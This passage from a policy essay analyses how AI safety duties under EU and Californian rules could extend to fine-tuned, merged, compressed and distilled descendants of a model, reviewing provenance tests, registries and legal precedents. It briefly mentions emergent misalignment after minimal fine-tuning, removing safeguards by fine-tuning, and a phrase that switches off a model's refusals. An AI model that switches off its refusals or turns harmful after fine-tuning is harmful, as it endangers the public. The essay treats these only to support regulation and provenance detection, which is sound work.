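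A rough calculation suggests that Composer 2 also passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The Commission estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. That formula is for models that use all their parameters at once, whereas Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. If K2 used the same number, its training took about

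6 × (3.2×10^10) × (1.55×10^13) ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP.

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor in which K2 and K2.5 contributed equal compute to Composer 2's successor. If so, the whole base would have taken about 6×10^24 FLOP, and Composer 2 about 2.4×10^25. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from, so Composer 2's total would exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if the estimate is twice too high. Kimi K2.5 on its own would fall below it. Neither Californian text would cover Composer 2, because the definitions in both begin with models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

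In 2025 the Commission wrote that few modifications might currently meet its one-third criterion. Cursor's Composer 2 met it within eight months. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the compute for the later Composer 2.5. That is about 17 times the EU threshold. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announces a model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. On the same rough figures, that model would need about 4×10^26 FLOP, enough to pass California's threshold without any inherited compute.

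### Small steps, merged models and compressed copies

A compute threshold works best when one company makes one large change. Suppose three companies fine-tune M in turn, each using a quarter of the compute behind the version it received. They spend 5×10^25, 6.3×10^25 and 7.8×10^25 FLOP. Together they add 1.9×10^26 FLOP, almost as much as A spent, but none uses more than a third of its starting model's compute or more than 10^26 FLOP of its own. If "the original model" in the EU test means the version each company received, only A is a provider. If it always means M, the third company is also a provider, because it used more than a third of M's compute. The guidelines do not specify which reading applies, or whether D must add up its own successive runs.

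SB 53 appears to add up the compute from successive training runs, at least when one company works on one model. Three runs of 4×10^25 FLOP would therefore bring D's total to 1.2×10^26 and make it a frontier developer. Under SB 1047, by contrast, if many companies had modified A's model in turn, each using 2.5×10^25 FLOP, every new version would still have counted as a derivative, and A would have remained answerable for it.

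The EU draft had a partial remedy, which Hacker and Holweg praise. It would also have made the modifier a provider if the combined compute crossed the systemic-risk threshold for the first time. For example, if a company added 2×10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 would cross the threshold. The draft would have covered the company even though it used less than a third of the original compute. The final guidelines drop the combined test, so a modified model can now pass the threshold without the modifier becoming its provider.

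A developer can also change a model with almost no compute by merging it with another of the same design, which means averaging their weights. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute that went into all the combined weights, so merging two unrelated models of 6×10^24 FLOP each gives 1.2×10^25, which is enough for a presumption of systemic risk. But developers often merge models that share an ancestor. Suppose both models came from one base of 6×10^24 FLOP, with 1×10^24 of fine-tuning each. The total is 1.4×10^25 if the base counts twice, which is above the threshold, and 8×10^24 if it counts once, which is below it. The guidelines have no rule for this overlap.

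SB 1047 handled merging more simply. It defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data, which merging does not do. A merged version of M would therefore probably have counted as a copy changed by other means, which would have made it a derivative regardless of how much the merging cost.

The same reasoning applies to compressed copies. Quantization, a common compression method, stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. It needs little or no training, so a third party who quantizes M does not become its provider in the EU or a frontier developer in California. Under SB 1047, the copy would have been a derivative of M. Compression may not make M more capable, but it lets people run M on cheaper hardware, which matters a great deal if M can help someone make a weapon. A definition of descent should therefore cover compressed copies regardless of how much compute was used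 to make them.

### Distillation

E has only M's answers, not its weights. SB 1047 defined every kind of derivative as a "copy" of a covered model, so E's model would not have counted as a derivative. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier model only if its own training took more than 10^26 FLOP.

Under the EU's rules, E must count the compute used to generate the training answers with M, unless the answers are publicly available. If E generated 100 answers and kept the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute A spent training M. E will usually be the provider of a general-purpose model if its total exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Using M does not by itself give E the systemic-risk duties, which apply only if E's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates E's model individually.

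Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has the same relevant capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption is sensible because a model trained on the original's answers about chemistry may acquire its dangerous knowledge, however little compute the training used. The exception for contrary evidence is also sensible, since another distilled model might learn only to summarize invoices.

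Deciding how much imitation counts is difficult. The web already contains a lot of text written by AI models, and any developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of M's answers by accident. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data for a related reason, which is that such data may be indistinguishable from everything else online. A statute that covered every model trained on any of M's outputs could soon cover nearly every new language model. New York's abandoned clause on distillation would have needed some limit to avoid this. A narrower rule could cover models whose developers deliberately collected M's outputs to reproduce its abilities. That rule would cover E, but not a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on a few of M's answers.

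### Changes in risk that compute misses

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. A company could also use very little compute to fine-tune a safe model on hate speech and turn it into a much more harmful chatbot. Some changes involve no training, such as giving a model new standing instructions or connecting it to sensitive documents.

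The one-third rule is especially loose for the largest models. D could use 6×10^25 FLOP to modify M without becoming a provider, although the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch with a sixth of that amount poses systemic risk. D would become a provider if it used 7×10^25 FLOP to teach M to translate more languages, even if this added no serious danger.

Under older European product law, whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect, regardless of how much work it took. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that someone substantially modifies a machine if they make a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, the test is whether the change affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters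 the product's intended purpose.

But such tests are harder to apply than a numerical threshold, and when a test is vague, companies may choose their methods to get the result they prefer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a business could steer a high-risk system with written examples instead of fine-tuning it, and then argue that it made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

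There is also little direct evidence of how much harm people cause by modifying models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds surprisingly few verifiable cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a particular modification led to a particular harm. This lack of evidence is a reason not to require a full safety assessment from every business that fine-tunes a model. It is a weaker reason to ignore changes that remove safeguards against biological weapons, since nobody should wait for a verified case of harm from those weapons before acting.

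### Adding an assessment of consequences

Hacker and Holweg consider treating every fine-tuning run as substantial until the company shows otherwise, and reject this as too burdensome for small firms. They also reject relying on compute alone. Their own proposal, the "compute and consequence scanning" test, keeps the EU's one-third line and adds a second way to become a provider:

1. If the modification used more than a third of the original compute, the modifier is presumed to be a provider.
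2. If it used less, or involved no training, the modifier examines what could go wrong because of the change. It becomes a provider if this examination reveals major new or increased risks.

Either result is enough, unless the modifier produces extensive evidence to the contrary. The examination borrows from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A significant increase in any risk relevant to the AI Act triggers the basic documentation and copyright duties, while the systemic-risk duties apply only if systemic risk changes.

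In their examples, a company that connects a model to its ordinary archive would usually stay outside the rule, but one that connects it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would not. They would also leave out a maintenance assistant that endangers factory workers by relying on an outdated manual. Testing the model against the same manual would not reveal the error, and the workers could sue the company that chose the manual. For D, the test would matter most at 1×10^25 FLOP. D would probably have no provider's duties if it trained M on customer-service transcripts, but it would have them if it trained M on detailed virology protocols, even though it was far below the line.

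This is a better test than compute alone, but it contains two rules that can conflict. Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it improved several kinds of risk and worsened only one, provided the improvements mattered most for the product's purpose. But they also write that a substantial increase in even one relevant risk should be enough to make a modification substantial. A drafter concerned with catastrophes should adopt only the second, stricter rule, because better accuracy in a medical chatbot does not make up for new help with pathogens.

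The other weakness is that D would assess its own work and would gain from finding nothing. Even an honest assessment may miss emergent misalignment, because a team listing foreseeable failures will not list one that is by definition unexpected, so someone has to test the modified model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose measuring behavioural change by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. When direct measurement is impractical, a regulator could use proxies such as the compute and data used for the change.

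D is well placed to make the comparison because it has both M and its own version and can run the same tests on both. A short set of tests for the most dangerous capabilities and the strength of the safeguards would cost far less than a full assessment. Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar division of labour, in which the original provider tests the base model under general conditions and the modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it.

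## Proving that one model descends from another

A rule that covers a model's derivatives binds another developer only if somebody can show that the developer's model came from the original. The developer might admit it, but has a reason not to if it wants to avoid testing and reporting. Public records often don't establish where a model came from. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026). More than 60 percent of the models have no documented parent. Developers can name one, but they may leave the field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter.

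A regulator can look for other evidence in the weights, the model's answers, marks that A planted before release, and official records. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on whether the regulator can inspect D's weights or only send questions to D's model.

### Comparing weights

Training a model from scratch begins with random weights, so two developers who train the same design on the same data will end up with different weights unless they also use the same starting weights. Fine-tuning begins with the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the child model keeps a trace of its parent's random starting weights.

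Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test for that trace. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of small computing units, and the position of each unit is an accident of the random start. The test works as follows:

1. It pairs up the units of the two models so that the partners are as alike as possible.
2. It compares the partners' positions. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, whereas in unrelated models the pairing looks like a shuffled deck.
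3. It combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test gave p-values close to zero for all 69 related pairs and much higher values, such as 0.36 and 0.60, for unrelated pairs.

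The trace also survived extensive further training. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training budget. Because the two models are the same size, the share of compute is about the same, which is above the EU's one-third threshold. A modification can therefore be large enough to shift legal responsibility and still leave the ancestry easy to detect. Shared training data did not produce a false match either, as the test found no relationship between two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

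The exact p-values hold only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has disguised the weights. Zhu and colleagues also offer a more robust test that works across architectures. It still detected a descendant after they retrained individual layers from scratch. This test has no mathematical guarantee, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked much like true p-values.

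Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both came from a common ancestor. If A trained M from scratch, this hardly matters, because any model related to M must descend from M or from an unfinished version of it. It matters if A built M on someone else's open-weight model, as Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. A match with M could then come from the shared base, even if the suspect took nothing from A. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to tell which model came first. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on, and the model's children should inherit that improvement.

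Two models can have similar weights even if neither descends from the other. Developers often train several sizes of a model by the same recipe, and the smaller ones are not derivatives of the largest unless the developer reused its weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier fingerprints often confused these same-series models with unrelated ones. The paper's own measure, which tracks how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer, made this distinction better. It also perfectly separated same-series models from models that share a base, which a rule about derivatives would need to do.

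These tests are starting to require little time and data. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and returns a result in about two minutes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 descendants in its main benchmark. If the user supplies a list of possible parents, it can also estimate the proportions in which they were merged. Monarch-7B's makers said they had mixed three models in proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, and the tool estimated 37, 35 and 29. But it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

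A law that relies on such tests must give the regulator the power to inspect weights, because D may keep its version on its own servers.

### Comparing answers

A regulator that doesn't have the weights of D's model can still query it over the internet. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect and the possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They infer descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

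The researchers tested this method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were correct. The researchers also assume that nobody is trying to hide a model's origin.

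Another reason similar answers are an unreliable sign of descent is that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its child, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their alternative test uses the order of the training data. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If A shuffled its data randomly, an unrelated model should show no trace of that order. The test therefore checks whether D's model assigns higher probability to A's later training texts than to A's earlier ones.

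Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. One OLMo model was still recognizable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although the researchers needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10^-4.

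This is much better evidence than similar answers, because the shuffling gives an exact limit on the rate of false accusations. But it works only with A's cooperation, since A holds the record of what it trained on and when. Developers may refuse to reveal that record for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

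Cheaper tests can still provide leads. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models' answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number. Among 165 commercially served models, the method assigned a model to its documented family 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. It also identified a service under a proprietary brand whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model, which would give a regulator good reason to ask about the service's underlying model.

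### Marks planted before release

A can prepare for a dispute by planting a mark in M. For example, it can fine-tune M to memorize a secret random string. If a suspect model completes the string when given the first part, it almost certainly descends from M. The test needs only ordinary access to the suspect, and it can still work if the suspect has been fine-tuned.

But A has to alter M before release, so this method cannot help with copies already in circulation. A mark may also become less useful once A reveals it to prove a case, because later holders will know what to look for.

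Developers can also watermark a model's answers by giving them a hidden statistical pattern. The software that generates the text usually adds the pattern, so F can leave it out by running M with different software. A could instead train the pattern into M's weights, but Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys such marks.

### Screening 10,000 models

Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false accusations when descendants are rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from M, with a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models. The test flags 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. If it also flags all 100 descendants, about half of the 199 flags are wrong. If it flags only 85 percent of the descendants, the middle of the range that Nikolić and colleagues report, 54 percent of the flags are wrong.

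The table shows how the result changes with the error rate, assuming that the test catches every descendant.

| Unrelated models wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 99% |

Nikolić and colleagues' positive findings were right far more often than this, but 383 of the 531 models in their larger benchmark were derivatives, compared with only one in a hundred in the regulator's pool.

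Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A flag from the 1 percent test barely meets that standard if the test misses nothing, and fails it if the test misses 15 descendants. On its own, the flag could justify demanding D's records or inspecting its weights, but not a fine. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, also expect such tests to be a first screen before more intensive checks. Their method lists a model's likely ancestors and limits the chance of leaving out a true one. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96 percent of the time. That limit suits a first screen, where the main worry is missing a descendant, but the method does not limit the chance of accusing the wrong company.

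The same test is much more persuasive when the regulator already has reason to suspect D. If a former employee's account puts the probability of descent at 50 percent, and the test detects 85 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models, a positive result raises that probability to about 99 percent.

A second test also helps if it is not prone to the same errors as the first. Two tests that compare answers might both falsely match a model trained on similar data, whereas a weight test would not. If the regulator follows up with a weight test and accepts only p-values below 10^-8, it should expect about 0.0001 chance matches among the 9,900 unrelated models. A mix-up of files or an undisclosed common ancestor is then a greater concern than chance. With those ruled out, such a match could satisfy a civil court that D's model inherited M's weights.

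Few studies are large enough to show that a method's false-positive rate is as low as 1 percent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but a tool with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method matched all 76 derivatives in a test to the correct base family out of six. Because all 76 belonged to one of those families, the result doesn't show how often the method would wrongly match an unrelated model to one of them.

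A regulator should publish its test, its reference models and its measured error rates before it accuses anyone. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

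### What a registry adds

A registry could give everyone an official list of the models a rule covers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes one that she and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country, and tell the government in confidence about the models' size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model.

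The duty to check would extend beyond A to D, which would have to confirm that M was registered before taking a licence. D could also lose the use of M if the government suspended it. But registration alone would not require D to test its own version or guard the weights.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, sets out a more detailed design. Developers would register any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, along with some smaller ones in high-risk fields, and would confirm or update each entry twice a year. They could group related versions into a family, and a new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or training data by about 20 percent. For M, the compute increase would be another 4×10^25 FLOP. For lesser changes, the developer would usually report only the new version's name.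 Developers that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover.

These families would group one developer's models but not trace descent from one company to another. The contents listed in the proposal's executive summary do not include a model's parent. A drafter who wants duties to carry over to a model's descendants should add the parent and a fingerprint of the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes each, so a registry could compare a suspect model with M without storing a copy of M that someone might steal.

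Signed histories could make the entries harder to alter. A would compute a hash of M, a short code that changes if anyone changes the file, and sign it with a private key. D would then sign a statement that gives the hash of its own version and names M's hash as the parent. Anyone could later confirm who made each statement and which file it described. However, D could still sign a false history that left M out.

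Records can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues strongly suggested that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, was trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation. Regulators should therefore check a sample of registered histories against the weights.

The larger problem is holders who never register. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons not to, such as the time it takes and the prospect of further regulation. Checks by buyers put pressure on companies that sell access to a model, but F has no buyers if it runs M only for itself. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check its registration. A registry also cannot list every copy of M once the weights are public. The rule should therefore make F's duties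 depend on holding or running M, so that F cannot escape them by not registering.

Hadfield wrote in early 2026 that the United States had no registry specifically for AI. New York's disclosure statements will come only from large frontier developers, so they will not show who else holds a model.

### Proving distillation

Weight tests cannot connect E's model to M, because E never had M's weights. Under the definition Zhu and colleagues use for their test, a distilled model is independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that examines weights can detect distillation.

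Comparing answers is also less convincing here. E's model may answer much as M does, but so may a model whose developer used similar training text and never used M. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test avoids that problem for fine-tuned models, but they tried it only on models that had inherited weights.

A watermark might help. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to produce watermarked text themselves. A could therefore watermark M's answers and look for the same pattern in the answers of E's model. The same research found that further fine-tuning weakens the learned pattern, so its absence would not prove that E's model was not trained on M's answers.

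The best evidence of distillation is probably outside the model. A's logs may record a vast number of systematic questions sent to M from E's account, and E's files may contain M's answers. Such evidence suits a rule limited to deliberate distillation, because it shows what E did and perhaps why. It is harder to find if E got the answers through someone else.

If E follows the EU's rules for counting compute, it will already have some record of the answers it generated with M. Lawmakers elsewhere could require developers to record which models' answers they deliberately used for training. A regulator could then penalize E for a false or missing record, a violation that may be easier to prove than how much E's model learned from M.

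## What older law shows about duties that follow an asset

Showing that D's model descends from M achieves little unless some rule makes D responsible for it. Courts and governments have made duties pass to later holders of land, contaminated sites, aircraft and nuclear material. These arrangements differ in whom they bind, how that person learns of the duty and who checks compliance.

### Land

In 1808 a landowner named Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square. The buyer, Elms, promised for himself and all later owners to keep the garden in repair and free of buildings. After several more sales, Moxhay bought the garden and claimed the right to build on it. His deed did not contain Elms's promise, but he admitted that he had known about it when he bought the garden. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld an order forbidding him to build.

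Lord Cottenham's reasons were mostly about fairness. Land under a restriction sells for less. If the restriction disappeared on resale, Elms could have bought the garden cheaply and sold it the next day at the full price. Tulk, who still owned houses on the square, would have lost what he had bargained for. The same argument would apply if A gave D a discount for taking on safety duties and D then sold its copy to someone who claimed to be free of them. However, courts have been less willing to enforce restrictions on resold goods than on land.

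Elms had also promised repairs, and English courts later refused to bind new owners to that kind of promise. The leading modern case, *Rhone and another v Stephens (Executrix)*, reported in Estates Gazette, concerned a house whose roof covered part of the cottage next door. The owner of both sold the cottage in 1960 and promised, for himself and later owners of the house, to keep that part of the roof watertight. Both properties changed hands, the roof fell into disrepair, and the cottage's new owners sued. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the promise did not bind the house's new owner.

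Lord Templeman explained that a restriction removes one of the rights that normally come with land, so a later owner never acquires that right. A duty to repair, by contrast, is a personal promise that binds only the person who made it. He quoted an 1881 judgment that a court could enforce such a duty only by making the owner "put his hand into his pocket".

A buyer who pays for land without notice of a restriction takes it free of that restriction. But a court held in 1906 that a squatter who gains ownership through long occupation is still bound by the restriction. F is more like the squatter than the buyer, because F paid nobody for M.

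Gasztowicz (2019) points out that later courts added two requirements that were not part of Lord Cottenham's reasoning. The promise must restrict how the owner uses the land, and it must benefit other land. The second requirement is also why neighbours do the checking. They see building work start and go to court. A safety duty on M protects the general public, so a statute would have to specify who may enforce it.

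Lawyers have found ways to bind later owners of land to duties to act. According to Estates Gazette, sellers of part of a building usually grant a long lease instead of full ownership, because both restrictions and duties to act pass from one tenant to the next. A later owner may also have to perform a promise that is tied to a right they want to use. In Maitland Chambers' *Alan Wilkinson v Kerdene Ltd (2013)*, the judge tied a maintenance charge to the right to use an access road. A developer could try something similar by supplying security fixes for a model only to holders who report incidents.

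### Contaminated sites

Legislatures can directly require later owners to act. The US Superfund law of 1980, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes the current owner and operator of a contaminated site liable for the cost of cleaning it up. It also covers whoever owned or operated the site when the waste was dumped, whoever arranged the disposal, and carriers who chose the site. A sale therefore adds a liable party without releasing the polluter. The buyer and seller may agree that one will reimburse the other, but no contract can transfer the liability.

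This severity discouraged people from buying and redeveloping old industrial land. From 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated with a few buyers individually. The Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* explains that Congress wanted a less laborious method and that in 2002 it created an exemption for the "bona fide prospective purchaser".

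Such a buyer must investigate the site before the purchase. A buyer who finds contamination and goes ahead anyway can still qualify for the exemption (EPA 2019). EPA's *Common Elements and Other Landowner Liability Guidance* lists the buyer's duties after the purchase, which include taking reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks and prevent new ones, obeying restrictions on the land's use and cooperating with the clean-up. The exemption excludes anyone affiliated with a liable party, including a company formed by reorganizing one.

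Even when the buyer is exempt, the government can claim the increase in the land's value if it cannot recover what it spent on the clean-up. If a $5 million clean-up raises a site's value from $2 million to $3.5 million, the government's claim on the land is at most $1.5 million.

A similar exemption would suit D. Before taking M's weights, D would check M's registry entry, read A's test results and run its own short set of tests. In return, D would not be liable for harm caused by A's training, though it would still have to guard its copy and maintain the safeguards. B, as A's affiliate, would get no exemption. Making the exemption depend on these checks would encourage D to look for problems, which a rule that excused only ignorant holders would discourage.

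The comparison between contaminated land and AI models fails if the holder disappears or goes bankrupt. The EPA can clean up a contaminated site itself and place a lien on the land because the site stays where it is, but a regulator can't secure a copy of a model if it can't find it.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance and expects the same condition in others of the same design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, a directive can require inspections, repairs or operating limits. Anyone who operates an aircraft without meeting the directive breaks the law each time they fly it. The duty applies regardless of when they bought the aircraft or what they promised the seller.

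The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* assigns each duty to the party able to carry it out. The company that holds the design approval must report defects and develop the correction, and owners and operators must ensure that their own aircraft comply. The FAA usually publishes a proposed directive for comment first. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to registered owners and operators, and it takes effect for them immediately. Mechanics check for outstanding directives during regular inspections.

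Of the four precedents, this one comes closest to fitting M. If researchers discover a short phrase that switches off M's refusals, A should develop the fix, because it knows how it trained M. C, D and F control their own copies, so each should install the fix before running M again. This division would avoid the main objection to placing every duty on one party, which was that the party would have to answer for things outside its knowledge or control.

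A Part 39 directive still applies to an aircraft after someone has altered the area it addresses. If the alteration prevents the owner from making the prescribed repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. The owner must also propose specific measures, unless they can show that the alteration removed the danger. For a known defect, this is better than a compute threshold, because D's version of M would remain covered however much D had trained it, until D showed that the defect was gone.

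But a directive addresses a danger that somebody has already found. It would not require D to test for a new danger that D's own fine-tuning introduced.

### Nuclear material

Australia's conditions on the uranium it exports also cover what others make from it. *Australia's uranium export policy*, published by the country's foreign ministry, DFAT, requires exported uranium "and its derivatives" to stay in peaceful use and under international inspection. DFAT's *Appendix B* also requires Australia's consent before anyone transfers the material to a third party, reprocesses it, or enriches it to 20 percent or more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

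Like an export control, these conditions follow the material abroad, but they rest on treaties. Australia has 25 such agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's nuclear material export obligations*. Each government then has to bind the companies on its own territory. Britain's national rules, described in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards annual report 2025*, require all holders of civil nuclear material to account for it and control it.

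Processing mixes uranium from many countries. DFAT's *Appendix C* describes a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium, has it converted in Canada, enriched in France and made into fuel in Japan, and sends the used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Nobody can pick out the Australian atoms afterwards, so the authorities track quantities. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, whose depositors expect to withdraw the right amount but not the same banknotes. There are two rules:

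- **Equivalence:** When Australian material loses its identity in a mixture, an equal quantity of the mixture counts as Australian. The operator may not substitute material of lower quality.
- **Proportionality:** When an operator processes the mixture, the Australian share of what went in becomes the Australian share of what comes out.

Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 30 tonnes of Australian uranium and 70 tonnes from elsewhere, and produces 10 tonnes of enriched uranium and 90 tonnes of depleted uranium. Australia's conditions then cover 3 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 27 tonnes of the depleted.

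The conditions even cover substances created after export. Reactors turn some uranium into plutonium, and the Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office (ASNO) includes that plutonium in its accounts. At the end of 2023, ASNO was tracking 238,741 tonnes of material overseas, including 232 tonnes of plutonium in irradiated form. According to ASNO's *Output 1.3*, ASNO notifies the receiving country of each shipment, that country confirms its arrival, and partner governments send yearly reports that ASNO compares with its own records.

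Such records can be hard to keep. From 1979 the United States tracked foreign nuclear material with an eight-character code that had room for four countries or organizations. *Obligations Accounting* (2013), from the American tracking system NMMSS, reports that some governments' conditions did not fit any of the four places, and that material could also acquire conditions from the equipment that processed it. NMMSS eventually abandoned the code. A model registry with a fixed number of spaces for parent models would have the same trouble with merged models.

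Proportional duties would not work for merged models. If M supplies 30 percent of a merged model's weights, the holder cannot sensibly perform 30 percent of a safety test, and M may be the source of all the dangerous knowledge. The whole duty should apply to the merged model unless its holder shows that the dangerous abilities did not carry over.

### The six features compared

The table scores the four precedents on six features that make a duty easier to pass on and enforce. The last two columns give scores for M's weights, first while A and its business partners keep them private and then after B has published them.

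| Feature | Land | Contaminated sites | Aircraft | Nuclear material | Closed weights | Public weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can identify the asset | Yes | Yes | Yes | By quantity only | Yes | Partly |
| Copies are few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfers pass a checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The new holder has notice | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
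| The holder can perform the duty | Yes, if it is a restriction | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Someone inspects | Neighbours only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Contaminated sites score "partly" twice because a buyer can miss buried waste and the clean-up may cost more than the owner has. Superfund works despite these weaknesses, so a precedent doesn't need a perfect score. But Superfund has the EPA to inspect sites and pay for clean-ups that owners cannot afford.

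Safety duties can follow a model with closed weights fairly well. The seller has to hand over a copy before the buyer can use the model, and can tell the buyer about the duties then. The handover is only a partial checkpoint because the seller runs it and may care more about the sale than about the buyer's safety practices. Inspection is also partial, because regulators get reports from the seller but not from the buyer.

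Public weights do badly on every feature. An expert can recognize M's weights, but only after getting access to them. F may have read the terms on M's download page, or may have received a renamed copy from someone who had removed the terms. F can keep M's safeguards switched on, but probably can't test M for dangerous capabilities the way A could. Nobody has to approve the download, and nobody inspects F's computer.

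### Whether prohibitions travel more easily than duties to act

Land law suggests that a prohibition passes to later holders more easily than a duty to act. The other precedents show that this limit applies mainly to private promises. Superfund makes owners pay, the FAA makes operators carry out repairs, and British nuclear rules make holders keep accounts, even if they never promised to. A legislature that wants D to test its version of M can require it.

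Prohibitions are still easier to obey than duties to act. F can comply with a ban on removing M's safeguards without spending money or understanding how M works. Testing M for help with biological weapons takes specialist skills, so if a law required it of every downloader, most would violate it.

A drafter can often get the benefit of both by forbidding use until somebody has done the required work. Airworthiness directives work this way, since an owner who can't afford a repair may leave the aircraft on the ground. The English rule about the access road is similar, because an owner who doesn't want the right need not pay for it. A rule for M could forbid anyone to run an untested modified version, or any version without working safeguards.

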